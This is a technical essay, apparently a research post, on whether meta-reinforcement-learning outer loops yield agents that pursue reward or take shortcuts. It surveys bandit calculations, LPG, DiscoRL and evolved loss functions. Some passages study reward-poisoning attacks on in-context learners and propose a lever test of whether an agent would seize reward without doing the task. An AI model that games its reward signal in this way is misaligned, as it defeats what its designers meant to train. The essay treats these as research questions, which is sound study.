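Suppose state A leads to state B without a reward, and B leads back to A with a reward of 1. The record contains each move once, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 1$, and both values start at zero. The first round raises B to 0.5 and leaves A at zero. The second raises B to 0.75 and also raises A to 0.125, since A leads to B and B now has some value. After many rounds, A approaches 2/3 and B approaches 4/3, the correct values.

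Wang and others (2025), a different group from the one at DeepMind, proved that with suitable weights each layer of a simplified transformer carries out one such round. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a single-layer network that writes down intermediate results and reads them back, as a language model does when it reasons in steps. The paper gives explicit weights that make each written step exactly one round of the formula above. The error then shrinks by at least a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor set by the length of the record. Doubling that length halves the floor, up to logarithmic factors.

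The researchers also trained the network from ten random starting points, using 16 written steps at a time. The weights grew where their construction predicts and stayed small elsewhere. The match is striking, but the training objective made it more likely. The objective measured the size of the TD update that remained after the written steps, so it was lowest when TD learning had nothing left to correct. An outer loop that scored only the reward an agent collects might find a different method. The proof shows only that these weights are among the best for the training objective in the limit of many steps, so other weights may do equally well.

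This system has a clearer internal estimate of reward than any of the agents above, but it only predicts the value of states under a fixed policy. It never chooses an action, so it isn't on even the lowest rung. The evidence for explicit reward pursuit therefore comes from separate systems. Trained agents change their choices in response to reward, and a trained transformer can compute expected reward from its context. The evidence doesn't include an experiment that changes the reward estimate inside a network trained for return and shows that its choices change as a result.

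### Larger agents

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces a path from *RL²* to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which Bauer and others presented in 2023 as adapting to new tasks from an open-ended space on a human timescale. Later work has given in-context learners much longer memories. ReLIC (2024), for example, extends in-context RL to 64,000 steps for agents with simulated bodies. According to Xie and colleagues, experiments show that such systems often perform better as the context grows, even on tasks quite unlike those in training, which memorizing the training tasks can't easily explain.

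An agent's improvement over time is weaker evidence that it responds to reward in a rich simulated world than in a bandit, where the only thing to learn is which arm gives the most reward. There, the agent can also use a longer context to learn where things are and what its actions do, and it could use this information to get better at a fixed goal while ignoring its reward input. Removing that input, as Wang and colleagues did on their small tasks, would help to distinguish this from learning from reward. Moving the reward while leaving the rest of the world unchanged would be a more direct test.

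These experiments can't test the third rung, choosing reward over the task, because doing the task is the only way to get the reward, whether the task is picking the right photograph, reaching the goal or pulling the better arm of a bandit. A tester could separate the two by adding a lever to a maze that sends a 1 to the reward input without the agent having to reach the goal, and no longer rewarding the agent for reaching it.

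A two-button agent trained to walk to the goal would keep walking there. An agent with a working inner learner might pull the lever by accident, observe the reward and pull it again, because it would treat the lever much like another arm of a bandit. But if every training task had put the reward at the same kind of goal, the network could have learned to use reward only to locate the goal, and a reward from a lever might not change its behavior.

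## Which training tasks produce reward-driven learning and which produce shortcuts

Whether an outer loop builds an agent that follows its reward depends partly on how much doing so improves the agent's performance on the training tasks. We can calculate this improvement for a simple bandit.

### What reading the reward is worth

Suppose an episode lasts 20 pulls, and one arm gives a point on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%. The arms don't swap during an episode, and left is the good arm in a share $p$ of the training tasks. One agent always pulls left. Another starts on the left but reads its rewards, knows after three pulls which arm is good, and uses that arm for the other 17. If left is good, both average 16 points. If right is good, the first averages 4, while the second gets 0.6 from its first three pulls and 13.6 from the rest. Averaged over all tasks, reading the reward adds

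$$(1-p)\times 17\times(0.8-0.2)=10.2\,(1-p).$$

| Tasks where left is good | Always left | Reads its reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 14.8 | 15.8 | 1.0 |
| 98% | 15.8 | 16.0 | 0.2 |

The main simplification is the assumption that three pulls always reveal the good arm. A real learner sometimes leaves a good arm after bad luck, and it needs more evidence to give up an arm that is nearly always good. An exact calculation for the best possible learner gives gains of 5.2 in the first row and 0.15 in the last, so the simplification changes the results little. The calculation also ignores how much computation the learner needs and how hard it is to find such a learner by training.

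Noisy scores make small gains hard for a real outer loop to detect, though a perfect one would select for even the smallest. Suppose the outer loop tested the two agents on separately drawn tasks until the expected difference in their scores was twice its standard error. That would take about seven episodes per agent if left were good in half the tasks, and about 900 if left were good in 98% of them. Meta-RL training often runs for many thousands of episodes, so 900 isn't prohibitive, but the small improvement has to compete with every other change to the network that raises the score.

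All this assumes that reward is the agent's only clue to which arm is good. If a light always marked the good arm, reading the reward would add nothing at any value of $p$. Varied tasks therefore make reward useful only if the agent has no easier way to tell them apart.

### Tasks that the agent can recognize

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, studied this problem in supervised learning, where a few worked examples from each new task play the part that reward plays in meta-RL. If a network can recognize the task from the question alone, it can store the answers for all the training tasks in its weights and ignore the examples. Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as

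$$I(\hat y^*;\mathcal D\mid x^*,\theta)=0,$$

which means that once we know the question $x^*$ and the weights $\theta$, the examples $\mathcal D$ carry no information about the network's answer $\hat y^*$.

In one experiment, the network had to estimate from an image how far an object was rotated from its standard position. Each object had its own standard position, which the network could infer from examples. With only 50 training objects, a network could instead memorize all the standard positions, but it then failed on the 15 new objects in the test. In some training runs the network memorized the positions, and in others it learned to use the examples. The memorizing networks had lower training error, so an outer loop that selected on training score alone would have selected the shortcut.

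Another experiment used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Researchers normally shuffle the labels between tasks, so a character may be class 3 in one task and class 7 in the next, and a model can only work out the current label from the examples. Yin and colleagues instead gave each character a fixed label and tested MAML, a standard method that learns starting weights that should adapt to a new task in a few gradient steps. With 20 classes and one example of each, MAML classified 7.8% of new characters correctly, compared with 5% for guessing.

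Their remedy was to make memorization expensive. They added noise to the weights that don't adapt to each task and penalized the information those weights carry:

$$\text{loss}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,r(\theta)\big).$$

Here $q$ is the learned distribution of the weights, $r$ is a fixed bell curve that doesn't depend on the tasks, and $\beta$ sets how strongly departures from it are penalized. With this penalty, accuracy on the new characters rose to 83.3%. On the rotation task, the penalty cut the error of a second method from 8.48 to 2.89, while ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, only reduced it to 6.86. An outer loop can therefore be made to build a learner from tasks that don't require one, but its designers have to add a pressure that favors learning, such as this penalty.

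A recent RL agent shows a similar contrast. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) built an agent whose memory is a small network that keeps training itself during each episode, then tested the agent with this training switched off. Switching it off made little difference on robot-arm tasks where the agent sees the goal and mainly has to recognize the kind of task. In a maze with reward only at the goal, success dropped sharply. On a pushing task with a hidden goal, the agent without this training did much worse in its first episode and still hadn't caught up after 25 episodes.

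This experiment removed a kind of memory, not the reward. The agent also needs to remember where it has been in the maze, so the drop doesn't show how much it learned from reward. The full agent succeeded more than half the time on kinds of robot-arm tasks it hadn't seen in training, but the goal was in view, so it may have needed little help from reward there either.

### Learning the statistics of the tasks

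An agent that has to use feedback may still use it in a way the designers didn't intend. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, gave people and agents a seven-by-seven board of covered tiles with one red tile showing. The aim was to uncover all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible. Agents gained a point for a red tile, lost one for a blue tile and gained ten for the last red one. Simple rules generated the boards, so the red tiles always formed a chain, a tree or a loop.

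To test whether a player used these rules, Kumar and colleagues made boards with the same statistics but without the rules. They trained a small network to predict a hidden tile from all the others, which it did with about 99% accuracy on the original boards. They then started with random boards and repeatedly redrew each tile according to the network's predictions. The resulting boards matched the originals on measures such as how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour, but they didn't have to form chains, trees or loops.

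One recurrent agent of the *RL²* kind trained for a million episodes on rule-based boards, and another trained for a million on boards without rules. Twenty-five people played each type without any training. People did better on the rule-based boards, where they uncovered fewer blue tiles, while the agents did better on the boards without rules. On rule-based boards, people chose red tiles more often in the second half of a game, as we'd expect if they first worked out the shape and then followed it, whereas the agents' success rate fell.

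People beat the agents on both types of board, so the agents may simply have been worse players. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave the agent a convolutional layer, which makes it easier for a network to use relationships between nearby tiles. The new agent beat people on the boards without rules but still lost to them on the rule-based ones.

I expect a fair comparison to be hard here, though, because a neural network generated the control boards and may have filled them with the patterns that are easy for neural networks.

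Kumar and colleagues note that networks learn such boards more easily. They tested each agent on the type of board it had trained on, so the experiment shows a difference in strategy but not what happens when the regularity breaks. It also provides little evidence about reward, because the colour of an uncovered tile already shows whether the agent gained or lost a point.

In the bandit, the outer loop may fail to produce learning because the benefit is so small. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) found that training can fail in this way even when the benefit is large. In the game, the player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable and then drops them into a cauldron for between −3 and 15 points each. The potions' effects stay the same for ten rounds and then change. There are 167,424 possible sets of rules, which the game calls chemistries, but some principles always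 hold, such as that potions come in pairs with opposite effects.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dips at random until a stone reaches its top value | 145.7 |
| First trained agent (IMPALA) | 140.2 |
| Second trained agent (VMPO) | 156.2 |
| VMPO on a version without vision or movement | 155.4 |
| Ideal Bayesian learner | 284.4 |
| Player who knows the chemistry from the start | 288.5 |

After 20 billion steps of training, the best agent had closed less than 8% of the gap between random dipping and the ideal learner. Removing vision and movement didn't help, so they weren't the obstacle. Knowing the chemistry in advance is worth only about four points (last two rows), so a good learner can work it out very quickly. The agent's dipping exposed enough information to identify the chemistry, but unlike the ideal learner, the agent used no fewer potions in the tenth round than in the first.

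Giving the agent a list of the chemistries that were still possible improved its score. Its score also improved with an extra training objective, which had the network report how many stones and potions of each kind were on the table. In the version without vision or movement, an agent trained this way came close to the ideal learner without any extra information during the test. The tasks and rewards hadn't changed, so the task distribution alone doesn't determine whether training produces a shortcut or a learner.

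Each stone also has a marker whose brightness shows the stone's value. An agent that dips the stone until the marker is bright can therefore ignore its reward input, much like the bandit agent with the light.

### When agents start to explore

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, studied when an agent explores without a bonus for doing so. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model with three billion parameters to predict the value of each available action from recent actions, observations and rewards. The environments were a three-armed bandit and a grid with holes to avoid and a larger reward for reaching the goal sooner.

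An environment stayed the same for a block of episodes. After each episode, the block ended with probability $1/n$, so it lasted $n$ episodes on average. In the table, random play scores 0 and a player who already knows the environment scores 1. Thompson sampling draws a payoff for each arm from the current posterior distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw.

| Average block length | Agent, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Agent, grid |
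|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration requires an environment that recurs. But some of the decline as blocks get shorter would happen to any learner, because it has less time to use what it has found out. Thompson sampling also declines, even though it wasn't trained on short blocks. One could test whether short blocks produce agents that can't explore by training an agent on short blocks and then testing it on long ones.

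The results for memory are clearer. Cutting the agent's record from 1,024 tokens (the units of the model's input) to 32 lowered its bandit score from 0.70 to −0.05. The grid task needed a longer memory because its episodes are longer. Cutting the record to 256 tokens was enough to lower the grid score from 0.67 to 0.12.

They had also expected agents to explore only if training gave weight to rewards in later episodes. When they removed that weight, the score on the grid dropped to 0.41, but the bandit agent did about as well as before. They suggest that the model's predictions vary with the details of its record much as random draws would, so choosing the highest prediction works somewhat like Thompson sampling. They admit they have no theoretical proof of this. If they are right, an agent can explore even if training never rewarded it for the later benefits, and exploratory behaviour is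 weaker evidence of long-range reward pursuit than it looks.

This agent pursues reward explicitly, but like the agents in the experiments on internal rewards, it does so because researchers built it to choose the action with the highest predicted value.

### Learning from a guide

Agents can also learn during an episode by watching someone else. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 

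a paper from 2022, agents move around a simulated landscape and gain a point for each coloured sphere they visit in the right order. A wrong sphere costs a point. The order changes from task to task and nobody tells the agents what it is. With five spheres, a random guess is right one time in twelve. During training, a guide that knows the order accompanies the agent for part of the episode. The trained agents follow such a guide with their weights frozen, and they go on repeating its route after it has left.

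A defender of inner reward-maximizers has cited this work as an example of a simple outer algorithm producing a more sophisticated learner. It is a good example of that, but the agents may not observe reward at all. The paper describes a sensor that reports the type and distance of surrounding objects and the colours of the spheres, and it doesn't mention reward among the things the agents perceive. The network may still have a reward input elsewhere, but an agent that copies a guide doesn't need one. The training reward favoured copying, and the agent can earn that reward without observing it.

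The experimenters checked that the agents used the guide. Every task has two equally good orders, one the reverse of the other, and the agents consistently took the one the guide had shown them. Both orders earn the same points, so this doesn't show whether the agents also responded to reward. A guide that led them in a wrong order would be a better test. A pure imitator would keep following it and losing points, while an agent that learned from reward should eventually stop following it.

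The paper also proves that an agent can't learn to copy the guide if the agent sees everything that determines its reward and its learning algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each state. In that case the guide provides no information the agent still needs, so training doesn't favour paying attention to it.

### What the theory guarantees on new tasks

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives limits on how much return an agent can lose when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most

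$$\frac{\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{D(P\|Q)}+\sqrt{\frac{I(\theta;M_{1:n})}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i I(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)}{n}}\right].$$

The first term measures how far the training distribution $P$ is from the test distribution $Q$. The second measures how much the learner's weights $\theta$ reveal about the $n$ tasks it trained on, and the third does the same for the adjustments $\phi_i$ it makes within each task. Training on more tasks can shrink the second term but doesn't change the first.

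This bound guarantees very little in the bandit example. Suppose left is good in 98% of training tasks and in 50% of test tasks. Then $D$ is about 0.60, and the first term alone allows a loss of $1.09/(1-\gamma)$. The largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent could lose its entire return without violating the bound. An agent that always pulls left would actually drop from 15.8 points to 10.

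If we exchange the two distributions, $D$ rises to about 1.27 and the guarantee gets weaker still. But the ideal learner for evenly mixed tasks would lose nothing, because it averages about 15.2 points whichever arm is good. The bound is valid but loose here because it has to cover every possible learner. It measures the distance between two sets of tasks, which doesn't show whether training produced a habit or a learner.

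Liu also considers training on a broad set of tasks and testing on a narrow part of it. Adding training tasks that are mostly unrelated to the target helps only a little and can even weaken the guarantee. In the bandit, a million extra tasks where left is good would teach the agent very little about what to do when left is not good.

### Changing the reward the agent observes

The most direct way to find out how a trained agent uses its reward is to interfere with that reward. Removing the reward input from the bandit networks of 2016 reduced their performance to chance, and when the good arm was moved, they switched to its new position. A third test would be to leave the payoffs unchanged but falsify the reward value that the agent receives.

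*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) treats false rewards as a security problem. Most earlier work concerned attacks during training, but an attacker can also influence an agent that learns in context by corrupting its rewards during use. The paper's aim is a training procedure that makes such agents more robust.

If false rewards can mislead an agent, it responds to reward in a fairly literal way, because only the reward signal has changed and the actual payoffs are the same. This doesn't show that the agent pursues the signal itself. If reward is its only evidence about which arm has the better payoff, an agent that pursued the payoffs would be misled in the same way.

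If the trainers falsified some of the rewards an agent saw but scored it on the true payoffs, the outer loop would favour agents that passed up even a high reward when they had reason to think it was false. How much an agent relies on its reward input can therefore depend on the training tasks.

These tests take away, move or falsify the reward, but none makes the agent choose between the reward and completing the task. They therefore can't show whether an agent is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

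## What machine-discovered update rules compute

In the agents of the last two sections, one network both learned from reward and chose the actions, which makes it hard to tell what each part of the network does. A machine-discovered update rule separates learning from acting, so we can examine what the rule computes and then what kind of agent remains when the rule stops running.

Most hand-designed RL rules depend on predicting future reward. If an automated search independently produces rules that do the same, that is evidence that selection for performance favours mechanisms for estimating reward. The evidence is much weaker if the designers had already included a reward prediction among the rule's inputs.

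### Learned Policy Gradient

In 2020, Oh and colleagues trained an update rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). In each state, an LPG agent outputs a policy and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers between 0 and 1. Nobody assigned a meaning to these numbers, and at the start they have no effect on behaviour.

The rule itself is a recurrent network. After every 20 steps it reads the agent's record backwards, from the last step to the first, so that when it reaches an action its memory can already hold what happened afterwards. For each step it outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's weights then change in the direction

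$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;-\;\alpha_y\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\Big].$$

The first part is REINFORCE with $\hat\pi$ in place of the reward minus its baseline. The second part moves the agent's vector towards the target. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\alpha_y$ sets the step size.

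Reading backwards is enough when an action at step 3 leads to a reward at step 15. But most of the training episodes last between 20 and 2,000 steps, so much of the reward arrives after the record ends. Hand-designed rules handle this by bootstrapping, which means letting a later prediction stand in for reward that hasn't arrived yet. As *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) explains, a common target adds up the rewards for $n$ steps and then adds the estimated value $v$ of the state the agent has reached:

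$$G_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n}+\gamma^{n}v(s_{t+n}).$$

LPG had no value estimate to add. It did receive the agent's vector for the next state, but it could bootstrap from that vector only if it first trained the agent to make it useful. Meta-training therefore had to discover what to predict and how to use the prediction together, since each is useless without the other. Oh and colleagues stabilized meta-training with several measures, including penalties on overconfident predictions and on large targets, and a procedure that adjusted each agent's learning rate to its environment. Removing any of these tended to make meta-training very unstable.

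### How a meta-gradient is computed

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) computes a meta-gradient with the chain rule. The agent's updated parameters are a function of the update rule's parameters, and the agent's performance is a function of its updated parameters, so the meta-gradient is the product of the two derivatives.

The two-button agent makes the calculation short. Let $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ be the probability of pressing the first button, and give the rule two adjustable numbers, $\eta$ and $c$:

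$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,r\,(u-p)+c.$$

Here $u$ is 1 if the agent pressed the first button and 0 if it pressed the second. The number $\eta$ determines how the rule responds to reward, and $c$ pushes towards the first button whatever happens. Both start at zero, so the untrained rule does nothing. The agent starts at $p=0.5$, presses one button and receives one update. Its expected reward after the update is $J$.

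Suppose the first button gives one point and the second gives none. Raising $\theta'$ raises $J$ at a rate of $p(1-p)=0.25$. Raising $\eta$ raises $\theta'$ at a rate of 0.5 after a rewarded press and zero after an unrewarded one, or 0.25 on average. The meta-gradient for $\eta$ is therefore $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$. Raising $c$ raises $\theta'$ at a rate of 1 after either press, so its meta-gradient is 0.25.

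| | First button pays in every task | Each button pays in half the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-gradient for $\eta$ (respond to reward) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Meta-gradient for $c$ (push towards the first button) | 0.25 | 0 |

If the tasks never vary, the meta-gradient on the built-in habit, $c$, is four times as large as the one on the response to reward. If they do vary, the meta-gradients on $c$ cancel, leaving only the response to reward. LPG has no equivalent of $c$ because it never receives the identity of an action. The example also shows that designers don't have to specify that reward is good. The coefficient on reward could have gone negative, and the meta-gradient determines its sign.

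With many updates in a row, the effect of the rule on the agent accumulates. If each update adds $f_\eta(\theta_i)$ to the weights, then

$$\frac{d\theta_{i+1}}{d\eta}=\Big(I+\frac{\partial f_\eta}{\partial\theta_i}\Big)\frac{d\theta_i}{d\eta}+\frac{\partial f_\eta}{\partial\eta}.$$

The last term is the rule's direct effect on this update. The term before it carries forward the effect on all earlier updates, including how a changed agent responds differently to the same rule. Oh and colleagues had to cut this chain of effects short to save memory. The outer loop also needs extra experience to measure the updated agent. In *GREMLIN*, 43.0 million of the 224.8 million steps were spent on separate runs that measured agents instead of training them.

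### What the thirty numbers came to hold

On most of its training tasks, LPG did better than A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm that combines a policy gradient with a value estimate. The outer loop also used a policy gradient, so on these tasks the search found a better rule than the one that drove it. Oh and colleagues also trained a variant that was given a conventional value function and had to learn only the policy update. This variant was more stable during meta-training but ended up much worse than LPG and not clearly better than A2C, so LPG's vector was evidently more useful than a conventional value function.

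To see what the vector contained, they froze an agent's policy in a new grid world and let the rule update only $y$. Some of its numbers became large around rewarding objects and then spread to neighbouring squares, as true values do. They also trained a small network to calculate the true value of each state from $y$ and tested it on ten further grid worlds. At the rule's own discount factor, 0.995, the network was almost as accurate as a standard value-learning algorithm. The network could also recover values at lower discount factors, down to 0.9, which the standard algorithm's single number could not provide. A reward 20 steps away counts for 90% of its size at a discount of 0.995 but only 12% at 0.9, so the vector must have kept near and distant rewards partly separate.

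When Oh and colleagues started two agents with different random vectors, the rule brought these predictions to almost the same values in both. The objective rewarded only the agent's performance, so it didn't require the predictions to converge, and they could have cycled forever.

This is good evidence that a search can arrive at value-like predictions without a value function to copy. It's less clear how free the search was, because the designers gave LPG the inputs a bootstrapping rule needs: the discount factor and the agent's vector for the next state. They also chose short records and long episodes, so a rule without some forecast of later reward would have missed much of what the outer loop scored. The decoding result by itself shows only that $y$ contains information about value. To show that the rule relies on this information, one would have to alter $y$ and check whether the targets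 change.

LPG also worked on tasks very different from the toy tasks used to discover it. On Atari, a standard benchmark of old video games, agents trained with LPG beat human players on 14 games, although it remained behind A2C overall. Adding more toy tasks to the discovery set helped, especially a simple chain in which the agent's first choice determines a reward that arrives only at the end. This task probably helped because it is hard to do well on without carrying information about reward across a delay.

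### DiscoRL

Five years later, a larger group at Google DeepMind scaled the method to complex games and published the result in *Nature* as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure that *GREMLIN* later followed, in which a population of agents learns from one shared rule, the meta-network.

The agent now has five outputs, which *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) lists:

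| Output | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy $\pi$ | Observation | Action probabilities |
| Prediction $y$ | Observation | None assigned |
| Prediction $z$ | Observation and action | None assigned |
| Action value $q$ | Observation and action | Predefined: expected future reward |
| Auxiliary policy prediction $p$ | Observation and action | Predefined |

As in LPG, a recurrent network reads a stretch of experience backwards. It outputs targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$, and the agent moves towards them by reducing

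$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi,\pi_\theta)+D(\hat y,y_\theta)+D(\hat z,z_\theta)+L_{\mathrm{aux}}\big],$$

where $D$ is a distance of the same kind as in LPG and $L_{\mathrm{aux}}$ trains the two outputs with predefined meanings. LPG produced a single number that made the chosen action more or less likely. DiscoRL's meta-network gives a complete target for the policy, so it can also change the probabilities of actions the agent didn't take.

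The rule Disco57 was trained on 57 Atari games and scored 13.86 on them. This score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. Atari scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0 and a human tester is 1, so a typical result is far above human level. Disco57 outscored every published hand-designed rule in the comparison, including MuZero, which also took longer to run. The test used new agents but the same games the rule was trained on, so the score doesn't show whether the rule is good in general or just suited to Atari.

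The results on other games are better evidence of generality. With no further meta-training, Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on the survival game Crafter. It would have placed third in a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, without rewards tailored to the game. A second rule, Disco103, was trained on Atari, ProcGen and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison, reaching human level on Crafter and nearly matching MuZero on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

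Discovering the rules took a lot of compute. Disco57 took 128 agents and 1,024 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores for 64 hours, and Disco103 took 206 agents and 2,048 cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. The search found the best Atari rule after roughly 600 million steps per game, about as much experience as three ordinary training runs on each game. That is a small effort compared with decades of human algorithm design, though the search started from much of what that work had produced, including the form of the agent and its value output.

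### What DiscoRL's predictions track

Analysis of trained agents suggests that $y$ and $z$ provide information that the value estimate $q$ does not. Oh and colleagues found that these discovered predictions identify events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's future entropy. The predictions often spike shortly before a large reward. They also depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimate do.

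Entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are. A policy that picks between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of one bit, and a policy that picks one of them 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits. A prediction of future entropy therefore indicates whether the agent will soon settle on one action or keep choosing almost at random. It forecasts the agent's own behaviour, not reward. A rule might use it to set how much weight to give the outcomes that follow an action, but this is a guess, and nobody has a complete account of what each prediction does.

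There is firmer evidence that DiscoRL uses the agent's predictions. When the researchers disturbed the later predictions, the targets for earlier steps changed a great deal, which shows that DiscoRL bootstraps from quantities whose meaning emerged from the search. The decoding experiment on LPG did not include this kind of intervention.

The value output $q$ was there from the start, and the released rule apparently uses it directly, so it doesn't follow that the search found an alternative to reward prediction. In *disco-103*, a reimplementation of Disco103 with about 755,000 parameters, the network's inputs include rewards and advantages, according to Asystemoffields. An advantage is the estimated value of an action minus the average value of the state, so it estimates how much better than usual the action will turn out. With that supplied, a second value function in $y$ and $z$ was likely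 to add little, and the meta-gradient was more likely to shape them into something else. In LPG, which had no value output, the free predictions did come to resemble values.

*GREMLIN* used the same implementation but started again from random weights. Agents that learned under the untrained rule scored within 0.01 of random play, on a scale where 1 is the score of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values. After discovery on sixteen randomly generated games, new agents closed 97% of the gap to DQN on the eight games chosen because learning helped most there, though they did less well on games designed by people. The inputs and outputs were the same before and after discovery, so the search must have found how to turn them into learning, even if it didn't have to invent the value estimate.

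### Loss functions that people can read

Neural rules have to be analysed from outside. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by searching over formulas. The agent has a network $Q$ that gives each action a number, and it usually takes the action with the highest number. The search looks for a loss function (the quantity that training reduces) that makes those numbers useful. Each candidate is a program of at most 20 operations, such as adding, squaring or taking a maximum, and can use the state, action, reward, next state, discount and network.

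The outer loop is an evolutionary algorithm with a population of 300 programs. In each cycle it samples 25, copies the best with one random change, scores the copy by training agents with it, and removes the oldest program. A copy has to do well on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, before moving to harder tasks. The score is the average reward over the whole of training, so programs that train agents quickly have an advantage. A search evaluated around 20,000 programs in about three days on 300 processors.

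From random programs, with CartPole and a simulated moon landing as the training tasks, evolution arrived at

$$L=\Big(Q(s_t,a_t)-\big(r_t+\gamma\max_a Q_{\mathrm{targ}}(s_{t+1},a)\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $Q_{\mathrm{targ}}$ is an older copy of the network. This is the loss that DQN uses and the same idea as temporal-difference learning. With CartPole alone, the search found the same formula without the discount $\gamma$. The training tasks thus determined even this detail of a textbook rule.

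The search did rediscover the formula, since nothing in the starting population contained it. What it discovered was how to learn a reward prediction. The researchers had already built the agent to choose the action with the highest $Q$ value, so only losses that made $Q$ rank actions by their consequences could score well.

Starting the search from DQN gave better results, and the most interesting is a loss called DQNReg. If $\delta$ is the difference between $Q(s_t,a_t)$ and its target, then

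$$L_{\mathrm{DQNReg}}=\delta^2+0.1\,Q(s_t,a_t).$$

The extra term in DQNReg's loss lowers its value estimates. Co-Reyes and colleagues found that DQN often overestimates values, while DQNReg's estimates stay well below the true values and never converge to them. DQNReg still matched or beat DQN on every training and test task in their main comparison. They connect this result with earlier findings that overestimation harms learning. Another evolved loss, DQNClipped, has a similar effect, but mostly early in training, when overestimation is worst.

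A short calculation shows what DQNReg's agents are aiming for. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a $Q$ that is 0.05 below its target. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, the estimates therefore settle at

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r-0.05+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\big].$$

DQN would learn exactly these values if 0.05 points were subtracted from the reward at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, it would undervalue a task that never ended by five points. The evolved loss amounts to a change of reward, much like the small penalties that helped the hungry-thirsty agent. It may help in the same way, by encouraging exploration, and also by favouring short routes.

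The penalty can also teach the agent to earn less reward. Suppose a task pays 0.03 points for every step the agent survives, and the agent can end the episode at any time. Surviving is worth up to three points, but a DQNReg agent would count each step as a loss of 0.02, so it should learn to end the episode. A large network would only approximate this calculation, and Co-Reyes and colleagues didn't run such a test. Still, their search seems to have produced something close to an agent with a slightly different internal reward, which is the third view of what outer loops build, even though the search didn't include a reward function.

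### A learned limit on how fast to change

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, searched for a smaller part of the rule. Their starting point was PPO, which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely but limits how far the policy can move in one round. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old one, and $A$ its advantage. A rule of this type raises the average of

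$$\rho A-f(\rho,A),$$

where $f$, the drift function, is a penalty for moving. *Mirror Learning* (2022) proves that increasing a penalized objective of this kind is enough to guarantee a better policy. The penalty must never be negative, and both it and its slope must be zero where the policy hasn't changed. In principle, then, every candidate in the search raises reward, and the candidates differ in how quickly and reliably they do so in practice, where agents have only samples and approximate networks.

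The drift function was a small network that received only $\rho$, $A$ and combinations of them, and it started close to PPO's own penalty. Lu and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies, which need no meta-gradient through the agent's updates. The method adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the network's weights $\phi$, trains an agent to the end with each noisy version, and weights the noise by the final return $F$:

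$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\phi+\sigma\epsilon)\big]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\phi+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big].$$

This avoids the bias from truncating a meta-gradient, but it requires many complete training runs, with 32 variants in each of 672 generations.

The search trained on a single task, a simulated walking robot called Ant, but the resulting rule beat PPO on most of the other robot tasks too. Lu and colleagues then plotted the learned penalty and wrote down a formula with the same main features. For a positive advantage it is

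$$f(\rho,A)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((\rho-1)A-2\tanh((\rho-1)A/2)\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This formula, with a similar one for negative advantages, is Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO), and it performed as well as the network. The table gives the rate at which the objective still rises as an action becomes more likely.

| New probability divided by old | Modest advantage ($A=1$) | Very large advantage ($A=3$) |
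|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 2.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

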